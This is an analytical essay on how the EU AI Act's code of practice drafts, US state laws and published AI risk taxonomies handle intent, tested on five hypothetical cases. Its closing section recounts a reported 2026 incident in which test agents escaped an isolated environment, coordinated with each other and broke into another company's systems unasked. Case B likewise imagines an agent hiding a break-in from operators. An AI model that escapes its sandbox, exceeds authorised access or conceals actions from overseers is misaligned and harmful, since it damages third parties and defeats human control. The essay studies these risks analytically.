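Texas and the EU have both legislated on sexual deepfakes, so their rules can be compared directly. In a hypothetical case, a general image generator will undress anyone in a photograph on request. Its provider did not build it for that, but knows that people use it that way and has installed no safeguards. The Texas rule on developing such systems requires the sole intent of producing or distributing the unlawful images, so it appears not to cover this provider. The same provider breaks the law under the EU's 2026 amendment, because the images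 are a foreseeable and reproducible outcome and it did nothing to prevent them. The Texas rule is much easier for companies to comply with, but for this harm it does not cover the products likely to have the most users.

| Statute | Whose intent matters | What it decides |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 3(65) | Nobody's | Capability, impact and spread decide whether a risk is systemic |
| AI Act, Article 3(12) | Provider's, as its documents record it | What a system is for, which affects whether it is high-risk and who owes the duties |
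| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Nobody's; an objective is enough but so is an effect | Whether a manipulative practice is illegal |
| AI Act, Article 5 as amended in 2026 | Deployer's; for providers, a foreseeable outcome without safeguards is enough | Whether supplying or using a system that makes unlawful sexual material is illegal |
| Digital Services Act, Article 34 | That of people who manipulate the platform | What the platform must analyse when it assesses its risks |
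| California SB 53, as enacted | A hypothetical human's, for the listed crimes; the developer's good faith, for its statements | Whether a model's conduct can count towards catastrophic risk; whether a false statement is excused |
| New York RAISE Act, 2025 text | A hypothetical human's | Whether a model's autonomous conduct can count towards critical harm |
| Texas HB 149 | Developer's or deployer's | Whether developing or deploying the system is illegal |

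## How the EU code of practice took up intent and dropped it

The AI Act leaves much of the detail on systemic risk to a code of practice, a voluntary document that providers can sign to help show they are meeting their duties. Under Article 56, the code should identify the "type and nature" of systemic risks and, where appropriate, their sources. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, chose independent experts to chair the drafting. The experts published three drafts and a final text between November 2024 and July 2025. The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) listed intent among the attributes of a systemic risk, but the experts removed it from the list the following month.

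### Intent as an attribute in the first draft

The taxonomy in the first draft has three parts, which follow the wording of Article 56. The first lists six types of systemic risk: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; the automated use of models for AI research; persuasion and manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. The second, on the nature of the risks, covers attributes that affect how a provider may assess and reduce them. The third lists sources of risk, such as a model's capabilities or its number of users.

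Intent is one of eight attributes in the second part, with the possible values "Intentional, unintentional (including misalignment)". Another attribute is the actor driving the risk, which can be a state, a group, an individual, an autonomous AI agent or nobody identifiable. Since a systemic risk could have either value for intent, the drafters were using intent to sort risks, not as a condition. They gave a practical reason in the principles at the start of the document, which say that measures might need to differentiate between intentional and unintentional risks. For example, closing a criminal's account would not stop a model that breaks into servers without being instructed to.

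The label would have been hard to apply because the first draft does not specify whose intent counts, or whether it concerns an act or its result. In Case A, a criminal extorts money from several hundred companies, and the user's intent makes the risk intentional, though the provider wanted no attacks. In Case B, an autonomous AI agent carries out a break-in that no human wanted, so the value is presumably "unintentional". But both cases involve the same type of risk, cyber offence, and possibly the same model, so a provider assessing that type before release would have to enter both values. The drafters allowed for this by noting that their examples were not mutually exclusive, but it makes the label more useful for sorting particular scenarios than whole types of risk.

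Case E is harder to classify. Each employer intends its own rejections but not the lasting exclusion, so anyone filling in the form could defend either value.

Signatories had to use the six listed types when they identified risks, but they could choose whether to refer to the other parts of the taxonomy. A provider could therefore comply without ever recording whether a risk was intentional.

### The objections to the six types

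The AI Office invited participants to comment by 28 November 2024, two weeks after publication. Its survey form, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), had a separate question on the list of attributes. Participants could choose one of four answers, from removing the list to leaving it roughly as it was, and had 500 characters to explain their choice. The drafters later counted 354 submissions. The AI Office promised to keep the submissions confidential, so the comments that organisations chose to publish may not be representative.

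In December 2024, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, published a summary of its comments, *EU AI Act*. It objected that three of the six types of risk in the taxonomy relied mainly on "implicit models of malicious users". It named weapons and persuasion, and the third is presumably cyber offence. Hugging Face thought the most likely route to systemic harm was "unintentional" harm from companies deploying immature or unsuitable AI at unprecedented scale, and that the taxonomy missed this "nearly entirely".

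Its main example was the worldwide computer outage of 2024, caused by a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike. A failure in AI-generated code could have a similar effect, much as in Case C. Hugging Face also mentioned models that summarise a person's history so that an authority can decide on unemployment benefits. Several such systems might disadvantage the same group, and the errors would compound.

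The objection was largely fair. The first draft mentions major accidents only in a list of further risks that signatories *may* identify. Hugging Face did overlook some exceptions, since the risk type on persuasion also covers misinformation and the "homogenisation or oversimplification of knowledge", neither of which requires a malicious user. Its argument that accidents fit the AI Act's definition of systemic risk is also less convincing than its examples. It said that accidents arise from high-impact capabilities because companies market the systems as capable of writing secure code or judging complex cases. But the Act defines those capabilities by what the most advanced models can do, and companies can market systems as capable of more than that.

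Hugging Face's proposal still covered deliberate harm. It had three categories: inappropriate deployment in critical settings, information security problems that come with scale, and a drastic increase in abuse. The abuse category includes hackers who use a model to search terabytes of data for vulnerabilities and leaked passwords. The dispute was therefore about how much attention each kind of risk should get. Hugging Face had a commercial interest in the outcome, since it said the existing list favoured the large developers who had already built their safety policies around it. It also called the weapons risk remote, but it based that judgement on evidence from 2024, and newer models could prove it wrong.

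CDT Europe, a civil society organisation in Brussels, criticised the same list on different grounds. It argued that the drafters had put theoretical safety risks ahead of documented harms to fundamental rights. The list put discrimination last, although researchers had repeatedly found bias in general-purpose models. CDT Europe also objected to two qualifiers in the description of discrimination. "Large-scale" might lead providers to neglect small minorities, and "illegal" would exclude people whom existing equality law does not protect, such as those who lose out because of their socio-economic status.

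CDT Europe's argument was about evidence and did not depend on whether harm was deliberate or accidental. The risks it wanted to add included the generation of child sexual abuse material and sexual images of people without their consent, which it described as known outcomes of misuse. They also included privacy infringements, which can occur when a model repeats personal data from its training without anyone wanting it to. A taxonomy could include more accidents, as Hugging Face wanted, and still neglect these risks.

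### New attributes in the second draft

The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in December 2024, replaced the eight attributes with four considerations based on the nature of a risk. It kept speed and the course of events in a different form, and added irreversibility and asymmetric impact.

| Attribute in the first draft | Treatment in the second draft's four considerations |
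|---|---|
| Origin in the model's capabilities or distribution | Not included; a separate legal consideration requires a link to high-impact capabilities |
| Actor driving the risk | Replaced in part by "asymmetric impact", where a few actors or events can have significant effects |
| Intent | Not included |
| Novelty | Not included |
| Ratio of probability to severity | Not included |
| Speed, whether gradual, sudden or changing | "High velocity" |
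| Visibility, whether open or hidden | Not included |
| Course of events, whether linear or cascading | "Compounding or cascading" |
| No equivalent | "Irreversibility" |

The drafters gave no reason for removing intent. They said the main change was adding the considerations they had used to create the taxonomy. They also clarified that a capability is not a risk in itself.

Intent was probably dropped because the purpose of the list changed. In the first draft, the attributes described a risk that a provider had already identified, while in the second they helped to decide which risks were systemic. A risk is more likely to count as systemic if it develops quickly, because people have less time to respond, or if its harm cascades or is irreversible. Intent does not help a provider to decide, since both attacks and accidents can be systemic. Asymmetric impact is more useful because it applies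 equally to a small terrorist group and to a single faulty update.

This explanation does not account for every change. For example, the drafters removed visibility too, even though hidden harm is usually worse than visible harm. They may also have wanted to stay closer to the Act, since a voluntary code is a poor place to add criteria that the legislature left out. In a note added to the second draft, the AI Office said that "systemic risk" must have the same meaning for all providers, including those that do not sign the code, and that some of the considerations might therefore belong in its own guidelines.

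Intent remained in the part on sources of risk, which the second draft defines as elements that give rise to risks, including "actors and their intentions or activities". The first draft contains the same words, so the drafters did not add them to replace the attribute they had removed. The second draft did make this part more demanding by committing signatories to consider the listed sources in their risk analysis, including the potential number, capacity and willingness of "bad actors" to misuse the model. An assessor therefore did not need to label cyber offence as intentional, but did have to ask how many people might want to attack a hospital and whether they had the skill, since both directly affect the probability of harm.

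The second draft also addressed part of Hugging Face's objection. It listed additional risks that signatories committed to considering, including harm from model malfunction and "single points of failures" due to reliance on a small number of models. The first fits Case C well, and the second arguably covers Case E.

### Excluding deliberate discrimination

In one place, the second draft used intent to narrow a risk category. It described large-scale illegal discrimination as a risk from "model propensities", meaning tendencies in a model's behaviour, and added a note that the category did not include "the intentional misuse of models".

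Suppose a recruitment agency uses one of the most advanced models to screen two million job applications and instructs it to reject anyone who seems to be Muslim, which the model infers from names, schools and voluntary work. A second agency gives no such instruction, but its model rejects the same people because of a pattern it learned from its training data. Under the code's second draft, only the second agency's screening falls into the category of large-scale illegal discrimination.

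Some good reasons support the distinction. The second agency's problem is in the model, and the provider can find it by testing and correct it with further training. The first agency could have caused similar harm with a much simpler program, or with a few prejudiced recruiters, so the risk may not be specific to the most advanced models. Equality law already applies to an employer that discriminates deliberately. A neighbouring note protects lawful expression, so the drafters may have worried that providers would police what users write.

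But whether a model carries out a discriminatory instruction also depends on its propensities. A provider can train it to refuse, just as it can train a model to refuse to help with an attack. For cyber offence and weapons, the same draft expects providers to deal with malicious users, and it is difficult to see why discrimination should be different in principle. The comparison with a simple program also fails when the agency relies on the model to infer a person's religion from indirect evidence. In that case, a more capable model makes deliberate discrimination easier.

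The exclusion is also unclear in some cases. A third agency might notice that the scores are biased but keep using the model because it is cheap. In the terms of the *Model Penal Code*, it discriminates knowingly but not purposely. The note does not specify whether this counts as "intentional misuse". A provider that looked only at the rejections would see the same pattern at all three agencies, and would have an incentive to attribute it to its customers.

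The exclusion had less practical effect than its wording suggests, because signatories also had to consider any other risk with large-scale negative effects on fundamental rights, which could include deliberate discrimination. It was a reasonable limit on one set of tests for unwanted bias, but a mistake as a limit on what counts as a systemic risk. The drafters could have achieved most of what they wanted by asking how much the model's capabilities added to what the employer could already do.

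The word "illegal" is a more serious obstacle for Case E than the note is. No employer in the case misuses the model on purpose, but rejecting people with gaps in their work history is not illegal in itself. It may be indirect discrimination if it mostly affects women who have raised children and the employer cannot justify it.

### Misuse of every degree in the third draft

The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) moved discrimination from the main list to a list of other risks for potential consideration, although CDT Europe had asked for more emphasis on it. A provider had to assess it only if it was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. The draft also dropped the old category's note about intentional misuse. The drafters explained that other parts of the AI Act or other laws, such as data protection law and the Digital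 Services Act, were a better way to address some of the risks they had removed. They did not comment on whether the exclusion had been justified.

The third draft lists six considerations on the nature of systemic risks. It keeps the four from the second draft and adds two, a link to advanced capabilities and a significant impact. Intent is still absent, and the notes on changes do not mention it.

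A new measure on scenarios in the third draft refers to users' states of mind. For each risk it selects, a provider must work out at least one hypothetical course of events that leads to harm, taking into account reasonably foreseeable uses and misuses, "whether negligent, reckless, or wilful". These words resemble the degrees of culpability that criminal courts use to decide which defendants to punish, but the third draft uses them to prevent providers from ignoring any kind of user. For cyber offence, a provider would have to consider a careless security tester as well as an extortionist.

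After choosing a scenario, the provider has to decide how hard to push the model in testing. If the scenario involves someone misusing the model, the tests should match what that person could realistically get out of it. A lone amateur may not be able to retrain a model or connect it to specialised tools, but a foreign intelligence service probably could. An accident scenario has no such person to imitate, so intent is useful here because it changes the design of the test.

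The four main risks in the third draft mix deliberate and accidental harm:

- **Cyber offence** covers capabilities that could enable large-scale, sophisticated attacks. The glossary defines a cyberattack as an unauthorised action that compromises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of what is on a computer system. It does not require a hostile aim, so the agent's break-in in Case B would count as an attack even though no person wanted one.
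- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks** now include "attacks or accidents". The first draft had mentioned only attacks.
- **Harmful manipulation** covers the distortion of people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm on a large scale, including large-scale fraud. The risk exists if a system built on the model might use manipulative techniques "irrespective of the intention" of the system's provider or deployer.
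- **Loss of control** concerns the inability to oversee and control autonomous models. It can result from unintended tendencies and technical failures, but also from intentional modifications or attempts to get around safeguards.

The last definition allows for loss of control that begins with a deliberate act, contrary to the common assumption that misuse is deliberate and loss of control is accidental. For example, somebody might remove a model's safeguards on purpose and then be unable to stop the model. Under the first draft, an assessor would have had to label this case either intentional, because of the modification, or unintentional, because nobody intended what followed. The third draft includes both the modification and what followed in the same scenario.

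The drafters kept their principle that measures might need to distinguish between intentional and unintentional risks. They also kept the number and capacity of malicious actors among the sources of risk, but replaced these actors' "willingness" with their "motivation". Another source is a model's "misalignment with human intent or values". Here, an assessor judges the model's behaviour against human intent, and nobody needs to have wanted harm.

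### The final text

In July 2025, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues completed the part of the code on systemic risk, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*. Under this chapter, a signatory compiles a list of possible risks, analyses their nature and sources, and decides which are systemic. It must also treat a set of specified risks as systemic, whatever the result of that analysis.

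If the meaning of the taxonomy is in doubt, signatories agree to interpret it in light of the probability and severity of harm and the Act's definition of systemic risk. Neither mentions intent, so an intent requirement is hard to read into the taxonomy.

The measure on scenarios is much shorter than in the third draft and no longer refers to negligent, reckless or wilful misuse. It requires "appropriate" scenarios for each risk and lets signatories decide their number and level of detail. The longer wording was clearer, and without it a reluctant provider might argue that it can ignore careless users. That argument would be weak, because signatories also agree to interpret every measure in light of the aim of assessing and reducing systemic risks.

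The final text also adds a reference to sabotage. One method it suggests for signatories gathering background information on a risk is to review training data for signs of "poisoning or tampering", meaning that somebody has altered the data, for instance to make a model misbehave. The third draft suggested reviewing training data but did not mention such signs. The taxonomy still covers models that depart from what people want. *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, by the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner (BCLP), lists misalignment with human intent among the propensities in the appendix, alongside unreliable performance, lawlessness and discriminatory bias.

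The final text separates reporting harm from assigning blame. Signatories recognise that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing". They also recognise that relevant information is often dispersed and may be lost by the time they learn of an incident, so they need to keep records beforehand. In Case C, the provider could report the failed payments and hospital admissions without establishing whether an engineer had noticed the faulty routine. A court might later use the same records to decide whether the engineer had been reckless.

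## Intent as a dividing line in published AI risk taxonomies

The EU code removed intent from its taxonomy, but many other AI risk taxonomies still use it, and they differ on whose intent counts. A risk may count as intentional because a user wanted harm, because a company built a harmful product, or because a model took a step that it "knew" its developer would forbid. Two careful readers who agree on the facts of an event can therefore put it in opposite categories.

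### Accidents, misuse and structure

People working on AI safety long divided its dangers by intent, into accidents and deliberate misuse. In *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe argued that this division misses a third kind of danger, which they called structural. An analyst who looks only for a faulty system or a malicious person will overlook how a technology changes everybody's incentives. For example, if AI makes it easier to find an enemy's nuclear submarines, both sides have more reason to strike first in a crisis, even if every system works as designed and neither government wants a war.

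The AI researcher David Krueger objected in 2023 to dividing AI risks into accident and misuse. Calling a disaster an accident suggests that nobody foresaw it, when the people responsible may have known the danger and gone ahead, perhaps because competitors were close behind. In the terms of the *Model Penal Code*, the division covers purpose and negligence or bad luck, but has no obvious place for recklessness. In the variant of Case C where an engineer knowingly lets the faulty routine through, he is not misusing the model, but "accident" understates his responsibility for the result.

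*TASRA* (2023), by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, classifies society-wide risks by accountability: whose actions led to the risk, whether those people acted as one, and whether they acted deliberately. One type, wilful indifference, covers makers who allow their product to do widespread harm as a side effect of pursuing profit or influence. In *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues point out that TASRA focuses on stakeholders rather than categories of risk. This makes it more useful for deciding whom to regulate than what to measure.

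### Hostile users and hostile models

Dafoe also contributed to a later Google DeepMind paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025). It covers AI systems that match the top one per cent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and harms large enough to hurt humanity significantly. It distinguishes four areas of risk by features such as "which actor, if any, has bad intent".

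In misuse, the user intentionally instructs the system to do something harmful "against the intent of the developer". In misalignment, the system "knowingly" causes harm against the developer's intent. In a mistake, the system produces a short sequence of outputs that directly causes harm, without knowing that they would lead to consequences the developer did not intend. For example, an AI agent running a power grid might overload a transmission line because it does not know that the line needs maintenance. Structural risks arise from interactions among many people, organisations or AI systems, where changing one person's behaviour or one system's alignment or safety controls would not have prevented the harm.

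Shah and colleagues chose these areas because each requires different precautions. A company can guard against a hostile user by vetting customers, monitoring requests and training the model to refuse harmful ones. It can guard against a hostile model by improving the training, then limiting the model's access and supervising it constantly, as it would an untrusted employee. It can address mistakes with ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and releasing a product in stages. Structural risks often require new norms or institutions, which a single developer cannot create.

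The paper concentrates on misuse and misalignment and leaves the other two areas out of scope. It argues that standard safety practices have already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, and should work about as well for AI mistakes. That is plausible for a power grid with one operator but less reassuring for Case C, because a human programmer's slip usually stays in one program, while a popular coding model can repeat the same slip in thousands. Shah and colleagues could reply that even Case C falls short of their very high bar for severe harm.

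Shah and colleagues use the word "knowingly" in their definition of misalignment, and a footnote explains that they interpret it very broadly. It covers a model with a learned "instinctive" bias and a model whose training taught it to "honestly believe" that a harmful action is good. A model can therefore be misaligned without deceiving anyone or wishing anyone ill. This avoids some of the dispute about whether models have intentions, but an assessor still has to work out what the model has learned, which is difficult. An agent that breaks into a server may have learned that developers forbid break-ins, or may have no representation of the rule, and its actions could look the same in both cases.

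The four areas can also overlap. A misaligned model might recruit a criminal to help it copy itself off the company's computers, which would combine misalignment with misuse. Shah and colleagues say that their list is "not a categorization" and that some risks may fit none of the areas.

### "Systemic" as the remaining category

More than 100 independent experts wrote the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, with advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. The report divides AI risks into three categories. In malicious use, "actors deliberately use AI systems to cause harm". In malfunctions, systems "fail or behave in unexpected and harmful ways". Systemic risks arise "from widespread deployment across society and the economy".

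In practice, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "systemic" for the risks that remain after malice and failure. It has two chapters on these risks, one about jobs and the other about people's ability to make informed choices and act on them. If firms replace many junior writers with software that works well, those writers lose their jobs without any attacker or any fault in the software. The AI Act uses the term very differently. Cyberattacks and biological weapons can be systemic risks under the Act, but the report places them under malicious use. The Act's recital mentions loss of control as a systemic risk, but the report places it under malfunctions. The report notes this difference in usage in a footnote.

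The international report usually puts intended harms in other categories, but not all the risks in its residual category, systemic risks, are unintended. According to *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), the report's 2025 edition listed six systemic risks: labour market risks, a global divide in AI research, market concentration with single points of failure, environmental risks, privacy infringements and copyright infringements. A developer that trains a model on books without permission normally does so on purpose, whatever it believes about the law. A company may also aim for market concentration, since most companies want a larger market share. All six risks grow with the use of AI, and none is defined by deliberate harm.

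The boundary with malicious use is also loose. The chapter on manipulation is in the malicious category, but it covers companion apps that make users emotionally dependent without anyone intending it. These apps also appear under systemic risks, in the chapter on human autonomy. The experts acknowledge that a risk can belong to several categories and that the three categories don't cover every risk.

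### Counting intent in the literature

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) tried to combine the competing taxonomies in one database, which researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland maintain. The original searches and expert consultations produced 17,288 separate records. Two reviewers screened 7,945 of them, using software that learned to predict which were relevant, and stopped when they seemed unlikely to find more relevant documents. They kept 43. Later suggestions from experts brought the total to 74 documents, which contribute 1,725 risks to the March 2026 version.

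Three labels describe the cause of each risk. Entity is the party that causes the risk, which can be a human, an AI system or "other". Intent can be intentional, unintentional or "other". Timing records whether the risk occurs before or after deployment. The team adapted this scheme from a 2016 taxonomy by Roman Yampolskiy, in which AI could become dangerous on purpose, by mistake, because of its environment or independently. They coded samples of risks, found ones that did not fit, and revised the categories over three rounds.

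A risk is intentional if it occurs as "an expected outcome from pursuing a goal", and unintentional if the outcome is unexpected. This definition covers more than purpose. If a company expects its chatbot to make some lonely users dependent and regrets this, but releases it anyway for profit, the dependence counts as intentional, although under the Penal Code the company acted knowingly at most. A reckless release is harder to label, because an outcome with a ten per cent chance is neither expected in the ordinary sense nor a complete surprise.

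Slattery and colleagues found enough information to code 1,480 of the risks, or 86 per cent. The labels divide almost equally:

| Intent | Share of coded risks |
|---|---|
| Intentional | 35% |
| Unintentional | 35% |
| Other | 30% |

"Other" contains risks whose source document does not specify intent and risks that can arise either intentionally or unintentionally. One example is an AI system that infringes people's privacy through the data it collects or the conclusions it draws, whether someone designed it to do so or nobody noticed that it did.

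The balance between intentional and unintentional risks has hardly changed as the database has grown. MIT Sloan reported that an earlier edition classed 35 per cent of risks as intentional and 37 per cent as unintentional. Over the same period, the share of risks that writers attributed to AI systems fell from 51 to 42 per cent. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) alone added nine frameworks and about 200 risk categories.

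Intent and entity overlap but are not the same. Harms that humans cause intentionally after deployment are the largest group, at 18 per cent of coded risks, followed by harms that AI systems cause unintentionally after deployment, at 14 per cent. But 5 per cent are harms that AI systems cause *intentionally* after deployment, and 4 per cent are harms that humans cause unintentionally at that stage. An assessor who treated "human" as a synonym for "deliberate" would mislabel a fair number of risks.

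These percentages measure what people have written about, not how likely or severe the risks are, and Slattery and colleagues do not claim otherwise. One reviewer coded each risk, discussing it with the team where relevant, and followed the source's own presentation of intent instead of inferring it. That is sensible for a literature review, but it means that a writer who calls every disaster an accident contributes only unintentional risks. The team has also not tested whether outsiders would assign the same labels. Still, the equal split suggests that a taxonomy covering only attacks or only accidents would omit a large part of what experts worry about.

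### The builder's intent and the user's ability

*A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran et al., 2025) distinguishes the intentions of a system's builder from those of its users. It compares a system designed for harm to a weapon, which is likely to do harm in any context, and a general-purpose system to a hammer, which a user can turn into a weapon or drop on somebody's foot. The paper presents the proceedings of the Columbia Convening on AI Openness and Safety, where more than 45 experts and practitioners met in November 2024 to discuss safety tools for openly available models.

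Anyone can download an openly available model and run it on their own computer, so the builder often never sees what users ask for. François and colleagues add that a user's intent is hard to discern in any case and may change over time. For example, a student might ask how computer viruses work out of curiosity and later decide to write one. François and colleagues therefore treat the user's ability as another important factor in potential harm. A model that would be dangerous in the hands of a careless virologist may be of little use to a hostile beginner.

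User ability is easier to include in a risk assessment than intent because a developer can study it before release by giving the same model to novices and specialists and comparing what each group manages to do. But ability does not entirely replace intent, because a gang of extortionists is likely to attack a hospital and the hospital's security team is not, even if the two are equally skilled.

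François and colleagues sort system-level harms into three groups. Intentional harms result from malice by the builder or the user. Unintentional harms come from systems built without harmful intent, sometimes because a user unknowingly misuses them. The third group, "inappropriate deployments", covers immature systems and systems whose shortcomings hurt people because somebody misunderstood how the model behaves. François and colleagues attribute these deployments mostly to a lack of diligence in defining what a system can and cannot do, and stress that they involve "no specific abuse". This group closely resembles the harm that Hugging Face said the EU code's first draft overlooked, and Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face contributed to the paper.

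The last two groups are hard to separate. If a hospital installs a transcription tool that invents medical treatments, the harm is unintentional, but the hospital has also deployed an immature system. Giving deployment its own group draws attention to a decision that somebody could have made differently. In that way, the deployment group is closer to the legal concept of negligence than to accident.

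### The five cases under four schemes

| Case | Shah and colleagues | Slattery and colleagues | *International AI Safety Report 2026* | François and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Directed attack | Misuse | Human, intentional | Malicious use | Intentional, because of the user |
| B. Unasked break-in | Misalignment if the model "knew" that the provider did not want it; otherwise a mistake | AI; break-in intentional, outage unintentional | Malfunction | Unintentional, or an inappropriate deployment |
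| C. Shared flaw | Mistake | AI, unintentional | Malfunction, with systemic features | Unintentional |
| D. Fraud model | No area fits | Human, intentional | Malicious use, if the weak model is in scope at all | Intentional, because of the builder |
| E. Same rejections everywhere | Structural risk | Human or other; rejections intentional, exclusion unintentional | Systemic risk | No group fits well |

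The schemes agree on Case A, where a hostile user acts against the provider's wishes. The other four cases lack this simplicity.

The schemes differ on whose intent counts in Case B. Shah and colleagues' definitions depend on what the model knew about the provider's wishes. If investigators found that the agent planned to hide the break-in from its operators, the case would move from mistake to misalignment. The same discovery would not change the classification under François and colleagues' scheme, which covers only the intent of builders and users. Slattery and colleagues' definition depends on whether the causing entity expected the outcome. The agent expected the break-in, which was a step in its plan to get the figures, but not the outage that followed. A coder would have to use whichever outcome the written description presents as the risk.

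Case C has two different kinds of cause. The model wrote bad code, which the international report explicitly lists among malfunctions, and thousands of programmers relied on the same model, without which the damage would not have spread to payments and hospital admissions. The 2025 edition's phrase "single points of failure" describes the second cause well. Under Shah and colleagues' scheme, the case is probably a mistake, because correcting a single model would have prevented it. The fit is imperfect because the outputs did not cause the harm "directly", since people accepted the code and it ran without trouble for two years.

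Shah and colleagues define misuse, misalignment and mistakes by contrast with what the developer intends, so their list has no place for a developer that wants to defraud people, as in Case D. The omission is understandable in a plan that an AI company wrote for its own use, since a company is unlikely to plan safeguards against its own malice, but a regulator that adopted the list would need another category. Slattery and colleagues' labels cover the fraud, but the provider in Case D and the criminal in Case A get the same labels for entity and intent, because both are human and both expect the harm. Only timing could separate them, as the fraud model was built to do harm before anyone deployed it. François and colleagues distinguish the two directly, though their comparison with a weapon needs some care because the model in Case D would be a weak weapon.

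In Case E, no scheme has a label for the group involved, many employers who separately make similar decisions. Shah and colleagues come closest with their test for structural risks. If one employer stopped using the model, the rejected candidates would still be rejected everywhere else. Changing the model to stop penalising gaps in work history would help these candidates, but as long as most employers rely on the same ranking, whoever is at the bottom will be rejected nearly everywhere. The label "inappropriate deployment" fits only if the model is immature or the employers misunderstand it, and it may be doing exactly what they expect.

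### Sorting by the area of harm

Uuk and colleagues avoid most of these difficulties by sorting systemic risks according to what they damage. They use the AI Act's definition of systemic risk. Three reviewers independently screened titles and abstracts from three databases, and resolved disagreements by discussion. From an initial pool of 1,781 documents they selected 86, which yielded 13 categories of risk:

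control, democracy, discrimination, economy, environment, fundamental rights, governance, harms to non-humans, information, irreversible change, power, security and warfare.

A separate list contains 50 sources of risk, such as gaps in knowledge, unclear responsibility and the speed at which AI systems operate, so an assessor can record a threat to the economy without first deciding whether a criminal or a programming error will cause it. The warfare category includes AI amplifying both the "effectiveness" and the "failures" of nuclear, chemical, biological and radiological weapons, so it covers planned attacks as well as mistaken launches.

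Case A fits under security, and Case E under economy or discrimination. Case C fits poorly because it disrupts the economy but also endangers patients, and the taxonomy has no category for major accidents or public health, although the AI Act's recital names both. Case B would probably go under control, which Uuk and colleagues define as AI acting against human interests because of misalignment, loss of control or "rogue AI". That category describes a cause more than a kind of harm, since a model that escapes control might then harm the economy, security or democracy. The taxonomy therefore doesn't fully separate harms from their sources.

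Slattery and colleagues have the same problem in their second taxonomy, which sorts risks into seven domains and 24 subdomains of hazard and harm. Six of the domains have names such as "privacy & security" or "misinformation", but the other is "malicious actors & misuse". A cyberattack belongs there because somebody meant to carry it out. Cause keeps reappearing in lists of harm, which suggests that the two are difficult to separate completely, at least when the lists come from a literature that already mixes them.

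Uuk and colleagues call their review a first version based on a rapid reading of the 86 documents, and they did not evaluate whether the risks were plausible. They also excluded blogs and websites, where much early discussion of AI safety took place. They observe that systemic risks rarely have a single source and tend to build up gradually, which fits Case E but not Case C, where all the programs fail within an hour.

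### Coding incidents that have already happened

Incident databases record harms after they occur, when evidence about intent may be available. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page presents a coding scheme from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. Two annotators classified each incident independently. They recorded the "probable level of intent" as accidental in 72 incidents, "deliberate or expected" in 4 and unclear in 24.

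The small number of deliberate incidents is weaker evidence of how rarely people intend harm than it seems, because the label describes the system's behaviour and doesn't require anyone to have wanted the harm. An incident counted as "deliberate or expected" if the system probably acted "more or less as expected" from the viewpoint of at least one person or organisation responsible for it, and as an accident if the harm came from the system acting unexpectedly. In Case E, the hiring model scores candidates as the employers expect, so the incident would be "deliberate or expected" even though no employer wanted to exclude anyone from the whole labour market.

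The later version on the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* page replaces this with a narrower question: "Was the AI intentionally developed or deployed to perform the harm?" Case E now gets a "no" because nobody designed or used the model for that purpose, while Case D gets a "yes". If a system was designed to do harm, annotators also record whether the reported harm was the expected one. If a military drone built to destroy tanks hit a school bus, the harm would plausibly be recorded as unexpected. Most of the other taxonomies don't distinguish between intending some harm and intending the harm that occurred.

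Under Slattery and colleagues' definitions, one set of counts on the AI Incident Database has 560 unintentional incidents, 416 intentional ones and 12 others, so about 42 per cent are intentional. In the MIT AI Risk Repository, whose labels come from an automated process using a large language model, the share is about half under the same definitions. CSET's 4 per cent is not comparable with either figure, because it covers different incidents and uses different definitions.

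Some of the contrast probably reflects a real change in how people use AI. The MIT AI Risk Repository finds that the share of intentional incidents has been rising. As a share of reports, fraud and targeted manipulation grew between 2021 and 2025, while failures of capability or robustness declined. Systems that generate video, voices or images now account for around half of all reported incidents. These tools make it easy to impersonate a relative or an executive, and victims often discover the deception after they have lost money.

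Reporting also affects the figures, because the database can include only incidents that somebody has noticed and attributed to AI. A fraud victim can describe what happened, and the police often investigate. An applicant in Case E receives ordinary rejection letters from different companies and may never learn that the same model scored every application.

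## Harm that no person intended: the AI agent break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-hosting company, though nobody at OpenAI had asked them to. The event closely resembles Case B, in which an agent breaks into a server to finish a report. Two detailed accounts of it appeared on 26 August. One is OpenAI's technical report, and the other is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written by two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a colleague from Redwood Research. Anyone who divides harm from AI into misuse and accident has to classify this event as one or the other.

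### What the testers asked for and what the agents did

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security holes. Each agent has to retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, from a target program to prove that it got in. The testers did ask for hacking, but only against the target and through one specified vulnerability. They ran the test in an environment they believed was isolated, and switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure the most the models could do.

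Many of the tasks had no solution, though ExploitGym's designers had not intended this. They estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the targets cannot be broken into by the specified route. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents at once and meant to keep them apart, but about 1,200 found a way to leave messages for one another on an internal software service, and roughly 700 went on to take part in the attack. About 95 per cent of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells to the public.

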